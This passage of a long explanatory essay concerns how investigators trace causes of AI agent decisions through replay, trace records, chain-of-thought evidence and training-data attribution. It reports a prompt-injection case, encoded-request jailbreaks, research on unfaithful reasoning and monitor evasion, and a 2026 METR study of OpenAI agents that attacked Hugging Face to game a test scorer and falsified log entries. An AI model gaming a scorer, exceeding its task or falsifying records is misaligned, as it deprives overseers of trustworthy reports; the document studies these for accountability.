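Mahale found the conditions for this cancellation in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. Fresh randomness doesn't help because the average outcome is 0.5, the same as the original outcome. The control group still gives −0.45, since it reflects what the tool call usually does.

The total effect is exactly zero only if the two influences are equally strong, and he never got an exact zero with other values of w. But a total effect close to zero can still mislead. With w = 0.6 in the same situation, the retrieval's total effect is only −0.10, while its direct effect is −0.30.

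Direct effects also have a weakness, because they can depend on runs that would rarely happen. In the original example, the −0.25 partly depends on the tool call approving a loan after an unfavourable file, which it does only 10% of the time.

Redrawing also fails when the agent is certain. If q is 1, the tool call always copies the file, so redrawing it changes nothing. The call's effect is then zero by every measure, even though it determines half of the outcome. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. Instead of redrawing, an investigator can force a different action. This is probably necessary for many real decisions, since a competent agent should be nearly certain about the obvious ones.

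Percentages are also a problem when a step influences the outcome in opposing ways. For example, a retrieved document might support approval but also prompt a later check that flags the application. Mahale had planned to rank steps by the share of their effect that passed through later steps. He then constructed a case where the total effect was +0.30 and the direct effect was −0.10, so the effect through later steps was +0.40, or 133% of the total. He now treats the share as undefined in such cases and wants analysts to report how many they excluded.

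### Which step "decided" the outcome

Shah's method allows five kinds of change: resampling an action, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history that the agent sees, and switching to another model. To locate a cause, it resamples each step many times and picks the latest one whose effect on the outcome is statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. In the refund example, it is the decision to refund, because the agent could still have refused at that point. Rewriting the confirmation message afterwards would not have recovered the money.

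Mahale tried this rule on 60 runs of his chain, and it selected the tool call every time. When he instead chose the step with the largest effect under the original randomness, it was the retrieval in 52 of the 60. He doesn't think either rule is wrong, because the tool call was the last chance to change the outcome and the retrieval made the bigger difference. A bank that wants to add a final check should probably put it just before the tool call, but an applicant who asks why she was refused learns more from the credit file. Saying that a step "caused" the refusal is therefore incomplete without the rule used to choose that step, much as an attribution is incomplete without its background data.

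The step that Shah's rule selects also depends on the number of reruns. The redrawn tool call changes only 10% of the time, so there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it never changes in ten reruns. The rule would then select an earlier step or none.

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a loan only if it both misreads a payslip and skips a check, and each mistake recurs in 30% of reruns. Redrawing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, so each gets credit for 70 points. But redrawing both lowers it only to 9%, a total of 91 points, so 140 is too many. Shah solves this with the Shapley value, the method of sharing credit on which SHAP is based. It averages a mistake's contribution over the possible orders:

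misreading added first: 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21
misreading added second: 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70
average: (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455

The skipped check gets the same. On a simulated chain with a total effect of 0.91, Shah's program estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for an irrelevant step.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose several corrections to each step, and counts a step as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. This is useful for repairing agents, but it can identify too many steps. Trying more corrections can add steps to those identified but never remove any, and a clever correction at one step may make up for a mistake at another.

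The cause may also lie in the agent's accumulated history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues on agents that played a repeated game of cooperation. When the researchers replaced rounds in the agents' history with invented rounds of cooperation, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Running such a test on the bank's agent would require knowing what history it had seen.

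### Running the agent again exactly

All of these experiments assume that an unaltered rerun would resemble the original. When a language model's temperature setting is zero, it always picks the most probable next token, so identical prompts should produce identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the language model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

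The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny difference can then change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and that may change all the text that follows. The bank could save its exact prompt, model and settings and still get a different letter because more people were using the server.

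Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after further improvements. The fix doesn't guarantee the same text on a different graphics processor or software version, so an investigator needs a record of both.

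The agent's surroundings can also be random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed set of actions, without using a language model. The saved copies were identical to the original states and the programs started from the same random seed, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored this position as well, all 24 continuations matched.

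The problem was easy to miss. Five copies of each restored state always matched one another, so comparing them would have suggested that replay worked. The final grade also always matched the live run's. The error showed up only when the replay was compared with the original sequence of events.

### The twelve records

Mahale derives a list of twelve requirements from the experiments he wants to make possible.

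| Purpose | Record or rule | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruct the run | 1. Identifier of the run, order of the steps, and whose output each step used | Small |
| | 2. Type of each step, such as a model call or a tool call | Small |
| | 3. Inputs and outputs of each step | Grows with use |
| | 4. Fixed rule that defines the outcome | Small |
| Replay it with a change | 5. Key from which the software generates each random number | Free at the start, impossible later |
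| | 6. Probabilities of the possible next tokens | Highest |
| | 7. Versions of the model, software and hardware | Small |
| | 8. Whether each tool is safe to run again | Small |
| | 9. Outside data that each tool read, and when | Grows with use |
| Let others contest the result | 10. Keep the trace as long as the system's documentation | Matter of policy |
| | 11. Make someone responsible for the whole trace, or let the parties join their parts | Matter of policy |
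| | 12. Report effects with their signs, and how many cases were excluded | Small |

He thinks most monitoring software already lets people reconstruct a run. The important addition is the records needed to replay a run, which, by his reading, EU law doesn't require.

The outcome rule must not rely on a language model. "The bank refused the loan" is a suitable outcome, but a model's rating of how polite the letter was would vary between reruns, and an investigator could mistake that variation for an effect of the step she changed. If the bank keeps the inputs and outputs elsewhere, the log can store just a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that reveals later changes.

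Random numbers are the first thing to plan to record. Programs usually draw them from a single sequence, so if a changed step uses one more number than the original did, every later step gets the wrong number. The experiment then has fresh randomness without anyone noticing. Mahale proposes calculating each number from the run's identifier, the step and the repetition, so that changing one step leaves the other steps' numbers the same. This takes almost no extra work when engineers are designing the system. But if the original numbers came from an unrecorded source, nobody can add them to the trace after a complaint.

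*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a partial workaround, an algorithm that infers random numbers that could have produced an observed text. Many sets of numbers can fit the same text, so an investigator learns what the agent might have written under other circumstances, but not what it would have written in that run. The answer also depends on her assumption about how the model uses random numbers to choose words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that methods of this type always make the original token more likely to reappear, which could make a change look less important than it was.

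In the four-step chain, the trace shows which kind of run occurred, because the tool call went against the file only if u was at least 0.9. That works only because the rule connecting u to the action is known. With a real agent, a trace that ends in "refuse" doesn't show what the agent would have done with the same random numbers and a different credit file.

The token probabilities matter because the same random number can lead to different choices merely because an option's range has moved. Suppose the agent originally approved, referred or refused with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different file changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The software lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where the random number falls. "Refer" is equally likely in both cases, but its range moves from 0.5–0.8 to 0.3–0.6. With the same random number, the two runs therefore make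 the same choice only 60% of the time. If the investigator has both sets of probabilities, she can pair the choices so that they agree as often as possible, here 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 80% of the time.

In one of Mahale's simulations with 32 possible tokens, simple reuse gave 41% agreement and the best pairing gave 82%. With 100,000 tokens, agreement under simple reuse could fall below 1%. The simulation used artificial probabilities, and Mahale warns that only the result for the best pairing carries over to other settings.

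Saving 100,000 probabilities at two bytes each takes 200 kilobytes per token, so a letter of 1,000 tokens would need 200 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for its text. Mahale would accept a summary of the probabilities, and says that estimates are still possible without them but less precise. A bank that can reproduce the model's calculations exactly could instead recompute the probabilities when someone complains.

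Rerunning an agent's tools might issue a second refund or send another letter. Shah avoids this by using mock tools. Mahale would have the software block unsafe tools from rerunning and record each blocked call. Reusing the tools' saved results also keeps the credit agency's newer data out of the experiment. But a trace contains results only for the requests the agent made. If a change leads the agent to request a different file, the investigator needs a copy of the database from the day of the original run, or has to guess what it would have returned.

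Not every question requires all twelve records. To estimate how much the outdated credit file mattered on average, the bank can use a control group and fresh randomness, so it doesn't need the original random numbers or token probabilities. It still needs the history up to that step, the right model and a working copy of the tools. The more demanding records are needed for claims about what would have happened in one particular run.

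### The experiment that nobody has run

Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the steps that look important in monitoring software are the ones that affect the outcome. It would rank steps by how long they took, how many tokens they produced and whether they were the final action, then compare these rankings with the steps' measured effects. He published the plan but didn't run the experiment, because he had no access to a live system making regulated decisions. His measures have been right on chains whose structure he chose himself. No company has tried to meet the twelve requirements, so his cost figures are estimates.

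Other evidence about replay is thin too. Shah validated his method only on simulated chains. His software is designed to report how often a replay matches the original actions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that he doesn't give that figure. In the other replay methods they examined, they found no measured rate of the kind they call for. They also had two AI coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

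The bank could measure its own replay rate before investigating any particular step. Suppose it reruns a refusal 100 times without changing anything, and the agent approves the loan 30 times. One approval after substituting the current credit file would then be weak evidence that the old file caused the refusal. The bank would need many reruns with each file, and it could attribute the refusal to the old file only if the approval rate with the current file was clearly above 30%.

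## Do an agent's logs and written reasoning show why it acted?

Investigators can't rerun a plane crash, so they rely on the flight recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots and argued that it would be critical for discovering how and why a robot had caused an accident.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a device that recorded a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator find out "exactly why" the robot had made the wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules, because the record would list the rules it applied. A language model doesn't work by applying such rules, and a complete record of its internal states would consist of billions of numbers. Analysts can interpret even a tiny network's numbers in many incompatible ways.

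Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They want it to store what the robot sensed, did and decided, "ideally with the reasons for those decisions". But in the draft's list of fields, the decision, its reason, and all the sensor readings and movements are optional. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour.

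### A staged accident

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested the recorder on an accident acted out by volunteers. One played Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered exoskeleton to lift heavy boxes. In the script, Paul scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, and a box falls on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who hadn't seen the script, interviewed everyone and examined the recorder's data, 12 values per second.

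They explained Paul's accident with high confidence. Every logged value had dropped to zero when he fell, so the exoskeleton had lost power, which matched his statement that it had stopped responding. The zeros didn't show why the power had failed. The organisers had disconnected it as part of the script.

The investigators were much less sure about the scuffle. Mike said Paul had pushed him on purpose, and Paul denied it. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul, but a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing his muscle signals. Even with those signals, the investigators might have established that Paul pushed Mike, but not that he meant to.

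### Matching possible causes to records

Unlike Paul's exoskeleton, many AI agents write out something that looks like their reasons. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, include this text in a list of what investigators need after an agent causes harm. EU law requires some AI companies to report serious incidents, but when they wrote, the EU hadn't explained how to analyse the causes. They propose looking for three kinds:

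- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out.

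An incident can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues think system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which then lead to the harm.

To test for these causes, investigators need activity logs, which contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. They also need system documentation, such as a history of changes, and access to the same version of the model. They need information about the tools, including their permissions, errors, and state before and after the agent used them.

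Suppose the bank's loan agent emails an applicant's credit file to a stranger. The bank might consider these explanations:

| Possible cause | Kind | Record that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document in the application contained hidden text telling the agent to forward the file | Contextual | The document as the agent received it |
| The email tool completed a half-typed name with the wrong address | Contextual | The tool's log and address book |
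| An update had removed the check on outgoing emails | System | History of changes to the scaffolding |
| The agent mistook the hidden text for an instruction from the bank | Cognitive | The agent's written reasoning |
| The agent recognised the text as suspicious but obeyed it | Cognitive | The agent's written reasoning |

An investigator finds hidden text with the stranger's full address in one of the documents. The agent typed the same address in full, so she can rule out the email tool's autocompletion. She then learns that an update removed the check on outgoing emails a week earlier. Both the hidden text and the update look like causes, and she can test this by replaying the run once without the text and once with the check restored. The bank can fix only the missing check, since it can't stop strangers from hiding text in documents.

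The last two explanations are harder to separate, because the agent would receive the same document and send the same email in either case. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real vulnerability, EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. They couldn't tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would want to see Copilot's written reasoning.

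Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person. This is sensible, but it can make the categories hard to apply. For example, some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when someone writes it in a simple code. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding. But the model has to decode the request to comply with it, so one could also call it a bad decision, and the inputs and outputs alone wouldn't show which description is right.

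Investigators may also find that the records no longer exist. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an agent does riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. A bank that deleted its logs after 30 days would have none to check if an applicant complained after six months.

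### Is the chain of thought a record of reasons?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. The model then uses this text as input, so the text can affect what it does next. But something in the prompt could also affect the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Turpin and colleagues' finding that written reasoning isn't always faithful.

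To measure how often this happens, researchers add something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether its chain of thought mentions it. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question and the model answers B. They then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor chose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. A careful experiment has to account for answers that would have changed anyway by chance.

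In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

At rates like these, an investigator can't infer much from what a chain of thought leaves out. Suppose the bank's agent refuses a loan after reading a note in which a manager calls the applicant unreliable. Its reasoning cites her debt and doesn't mention the note. Before reading the reasoning, the investigator thought there was a 50% chance that the note had caused the refusal. If the agent mentions such an influence 25% of the time, and never mentions a note that had no influence, the chance is now

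(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%

The omission has barely changed her view. If the agent mentioned such influences 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 5%.

Models may reveal that they used a piece of information much more often when they need to write in order to use it. A model can follow a hint that says "C" without any reasoning. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with more complicated hints. When the models had to work out in writing what a hint meant, their chains of thought nearly always revealed that they had used it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes between a chain of thought that only rationalises an answer the model could have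 reached anyway and one that is part of the calculation that produces the answer.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The bank's agent might have to write out its sums to work out an applicant's income from 12 payslips, so an investigator could probably find an arithmetic mistake in its reasoning. But the manager's note could influence the agent without it having to write out any reasoning. An agent that carried out a complicated fraud would probably have to write down much of its plan, though it might still leave out what prompted the fraud.

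Training can also make the reasoning less useful as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on their tasks before they cheated. When developers penalise models for writing such things, the models can learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping it. An investigator should find out whether the developer trained the model on its chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so results from 2025 models may not apply to newer ones.

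### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

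METR had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To check the transcripts for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely source of another six. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

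OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the larger set, the investigators could trace which agents had written and read each message and reconstruct how the agents' joint projects had developed.

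The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action, so the investigators had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They checked this method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

### Inferring a motive

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An AI model classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts around the time they joined the attack, and it could assign more than one reason to each agent.

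| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were being tested on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents (97 + 89 − 100) must have had both of the top two motives, so these counts don't establish which motive was the main one. When the AI model had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

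Other evidence from the agents' reasoning, messages and actions supports this conclusion about their motive. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. Before the attack, most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. But METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and just hoped to find something interesting.

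The chains of thought were especially useful for identifying a mistaken belief. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. With only a log of actions, an investigator could have seen the agents trying to evade a nonexistent check but would have had trouble explaining why.

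The investigators could have tested the motive more directly with an experiment, such as telling new copies of the agents how the scorer worked and seeing whether they still joined the attack. But OpenAI deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident, so METR couldn't query it. The investigators had to infer the motive from the existing records.

### When an agent can alter its own log

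Agents had created false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify the record of an action or its result. METR found only small, obvious tests of these methods, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes. A flight recorder with a one-way connection wouldn't prevent this, because it would store whatever false data the agent sent.

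METR also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of any. One agent suggested in its reasoning that its thoughts might not be logged. METR isn't sure why the agents seemed unconcerned about their reasoning being read, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. So the written reasoning may have been more trustworthy here than the record of actions, though that might not hold for a model that expected investigators to read its reasoning.

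### How confident METR was

The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR didn't catch the analysis agents lying, but isn't confident that it would have.

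METR therefore calls its answers preliminary, and says it understands this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It is fairly sure the agents knew the attack was outside their task, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. It is less sure that they rarely tried to deceive people. Its AI assistants found only a few weak examples, but could have missed stronger ones. METR also doesn't know why many agents stopped at the same time on 12 July.

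OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* still considered the terms too restrictive. They wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, gets.

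The largest gap concerns how the agents were trained. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed other agents' requests, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover this question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months. The investigators couldn't have determined this from the transcripts, which began only after training.

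## Do you need training records to explain a model?

METR's question about where the agents' misbehaviour came from required evidence from training. Some researchers think many claims about finished models do too, including claims about what a model's parts are for.

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, that researchers who look only at a finished network risk making up a purpose for whatever they find. She compares this to a belief Europeans held for centuries, that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was in by letting it show hospitality to a guest. After Darwin, the bird looked more like a dupe. A feature of a network might be left over from something that was useful earlier in training, like the human tailbone in evolution, or it might be a side effect of training that never had a use. Leftovers are plausible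 because networks change so much as they train. For example, a language model first behaves like a simple table of which words tend to follow each other, and picks up more complex linguistic patterns later.

She therefore suggests repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training. She and her colleagues had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. She suspected that each classifier was stuck in its cluster, but those in the worse cluster might have been learning slowly and would eventually have joined the better one. She couldn't tell which was true from the finished classifiers alone. The checkpoints showed that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more closely connected to it as training went on, although some others moved to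 a better cluster.

### Neurons that mattered early in training

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of picture. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this with an index:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for pictures of bees and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. This score doesn't establish that the neuron is a bee detector or that the network needs it to recognise bees.

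Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised selectivity during training, and one network's accuracy on new images rose by over 2%. Ranadive and colleagues found that disabling the most selective neurons in a trained ResNet-50 network did less damage than disabling random ones, but that result didn't explain why the network had selective neurons.

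The answer came from examining the network throughout training. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes. Disabling the selective neurons also did more damage early in training than later, although one of the three groups of layers didn't show this clearly. The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. Applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy significantly, but applying it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They concluded that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from an early phase in which they help the network learn.

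This changed the interpretation of the neurons from an unexplained feature to a leftover of something useful. The finding from the finished network, that the neurons no longer mattered much, still held. Even early in training, disabling random neurons did more damage than disabling selective ones. The strongest evidence came from the new training runs, because the checkpoints alone could show when selectivity rose but not whether the network depended on that rise. Saphra likewise writes that causal claims require interventions. The conclusion doesn't apply to every selective neuron, since those in the last group of layers remained important throughout training.

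### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Data attribution means finding which training examples caused a model's behaviour. Suppose someone wants to know whether a picture of a dog helped a network learn to recognise a picture of a sparrow. They could measure the network's loss (its error) on the sparrow picture immediately before and after each training step that used the dog picture. The total reduction in loss would be the dog picture's influence. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method based on this idea.

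In practice, nobody knows during training that someone will later ask about the sparrow. Training also uses many examples in each step, since using one at a time would be far too slow, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. TracIn therefore estimates the influence afterwards from checkpoints:

influence(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

The training example is z, the test example is z′, and wᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i. The learning rate ηᵢ sets the size of each training step. The gradient ∇ℓ is a list of how quickly the loss would rise as each parameter increased. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two gradients and adds the results. It is positive if a training step on the dog also reduces the loss on the sparrow.

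Here is the calculation for a network with two parameters, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Checkpoint | Dog's gradient | Sparrow's gradient | Dot product | Times 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | +0.4 |
| Last | (1, −2) | (1, 2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | −0.3 |

The sum is +0.1, so the dog helped slightly overall. Someone who kept only the last checkpoint would get −0.3 and conclude that the dog did harm.

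Reversals like this do occur. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. Training on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, then worsened them while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. When they retrained the network without the dog, the loss on the sparrow showed a similar pattern. They picked a network known to learn in stages, so the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are in large models.

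Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of the images in a standard collection. A mislabelled image should have an unusually large influence on its own loss, because the other images don't train the network to give it that label. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for two rival methods. The errors near the top also varied by checkpoint, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at an early one and more mislabelled trucks at a later one.

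The checkpoint formula is an approximation because it assumes that training used each example once between checkpoints, and it uses the next saved parameters in place of those the network had when it trained on the example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. TracIn also adds up immediate effects without accounting for what later training would have done. If a cat picture would have taught the network the same thing later, removing the dog picture might change nothing. The +0.1 therefore estimates how much the dog picture contributed to what the network learned, and it doesn't predict how a network trained without that picture would perform.

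### Methods that use only the final model

Influence functions need the training data and the final parameters, but no checkpoints. They estimate how a quantity q, such as the loss on the sparrow, would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on q = −∇q · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

H, called the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves around the final parameters. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which training sets to 3, the average of 1, 2 and 6. If the loss for each number is half its squared distance from the parameter, the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 3 because each of the three numbers adds 1. The influence of the 6 on the parameter is −(−3)/3 = +1, so removing it should lower the parameter from 3 to about 2. Retraining without the 6 would give 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is rough because the 6 is a third of the data,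 and it would be much more accurate for one number in a thousand.

The average of the numbers is the same in any order. Similarly, training the bank's logistic regression normally leads to the same best weights whatever order the loans come in. If a regulator asks why the model weighs young accounts so heavily, the bank can use the past loans and the training settings to work out which loans were responsible. It can also retrain the model without some of the loans and compare the weights. Neither method requires a log of the original training run.

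Neural networks have no single best solution, and the order of the training data can affect which solution they reach. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper co-written with Saphra, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that data seen later in training has more influence on the model. Asking which examples caused a behavior can therefore mean asking what each example contributed to this particular model, with the original order held fixed, or what it would contribute on average across many new models trained on reshuffled data. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two questions. Only the question about this particular model requires a record of the original run.

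### Testing attributions by retraining

Researchers test these methods by removing data and training again. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score:

1. Pick many random subsets of the training data to remove, for example 1% each time.
2. For each subset, retrain the model without it and measure the loss on a test example.
3. Predict the same losses by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
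4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A perfect ordering scores 1, and chance scores 0.

The score compares only the order of the predicted and real changes. If a method predicts that removing each of three subsets will change the loss by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, and the real changes are +0.6, +0.2 and −0.1, it scores 1 despite getting every size wrong. The amount of data removed also matters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 copies of GPT-2, each trained with half of the text removed, so its scores aren't comparable with those from tests that remove 1%.

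In 2020, Garima and colleagues dismissed replaying an entire training run as "obviously impractical". Five years later, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did it in *MAGIC*. Their method starts from the finished model's loss on a test example and works backwards through training. At each step, it loads the parameters and the batch of examples used, calculates how much each example's weight affected the final loss through that step, and carries the remaining sensitivity back to the step before. It recomputes most of the intermediate parameters instead of storing them all. It therefore needs the starting parameters, every batch in order, the optimiser's settings and fixed random numbers. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.)

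With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because they are designed to predict the average result of many training runs, and this test concerned a single run. But on Gemma-2B, a language model that had been fine-tuned (given a short extra round of training), MAGIC scored 0.97 while the older methods did no better than guessing.

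Later tests of MAGIC found both better and worse results. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), including Ilyas, reran it in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it in *MathaMAGICal* on small language models that they trained from scratch.

| Study | What MAGIC attributed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, 1% removed | 0.96 |
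| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Image classifier, 1% removed | 0.91 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Image classifier, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a small language model, 1% or 5% removed | Over 0.99 |
| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues | 100-step stretches of training from scratch | 0.86 to 0.99 |
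| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues | An entire training run from scratch | 0.17 to 0.22 |

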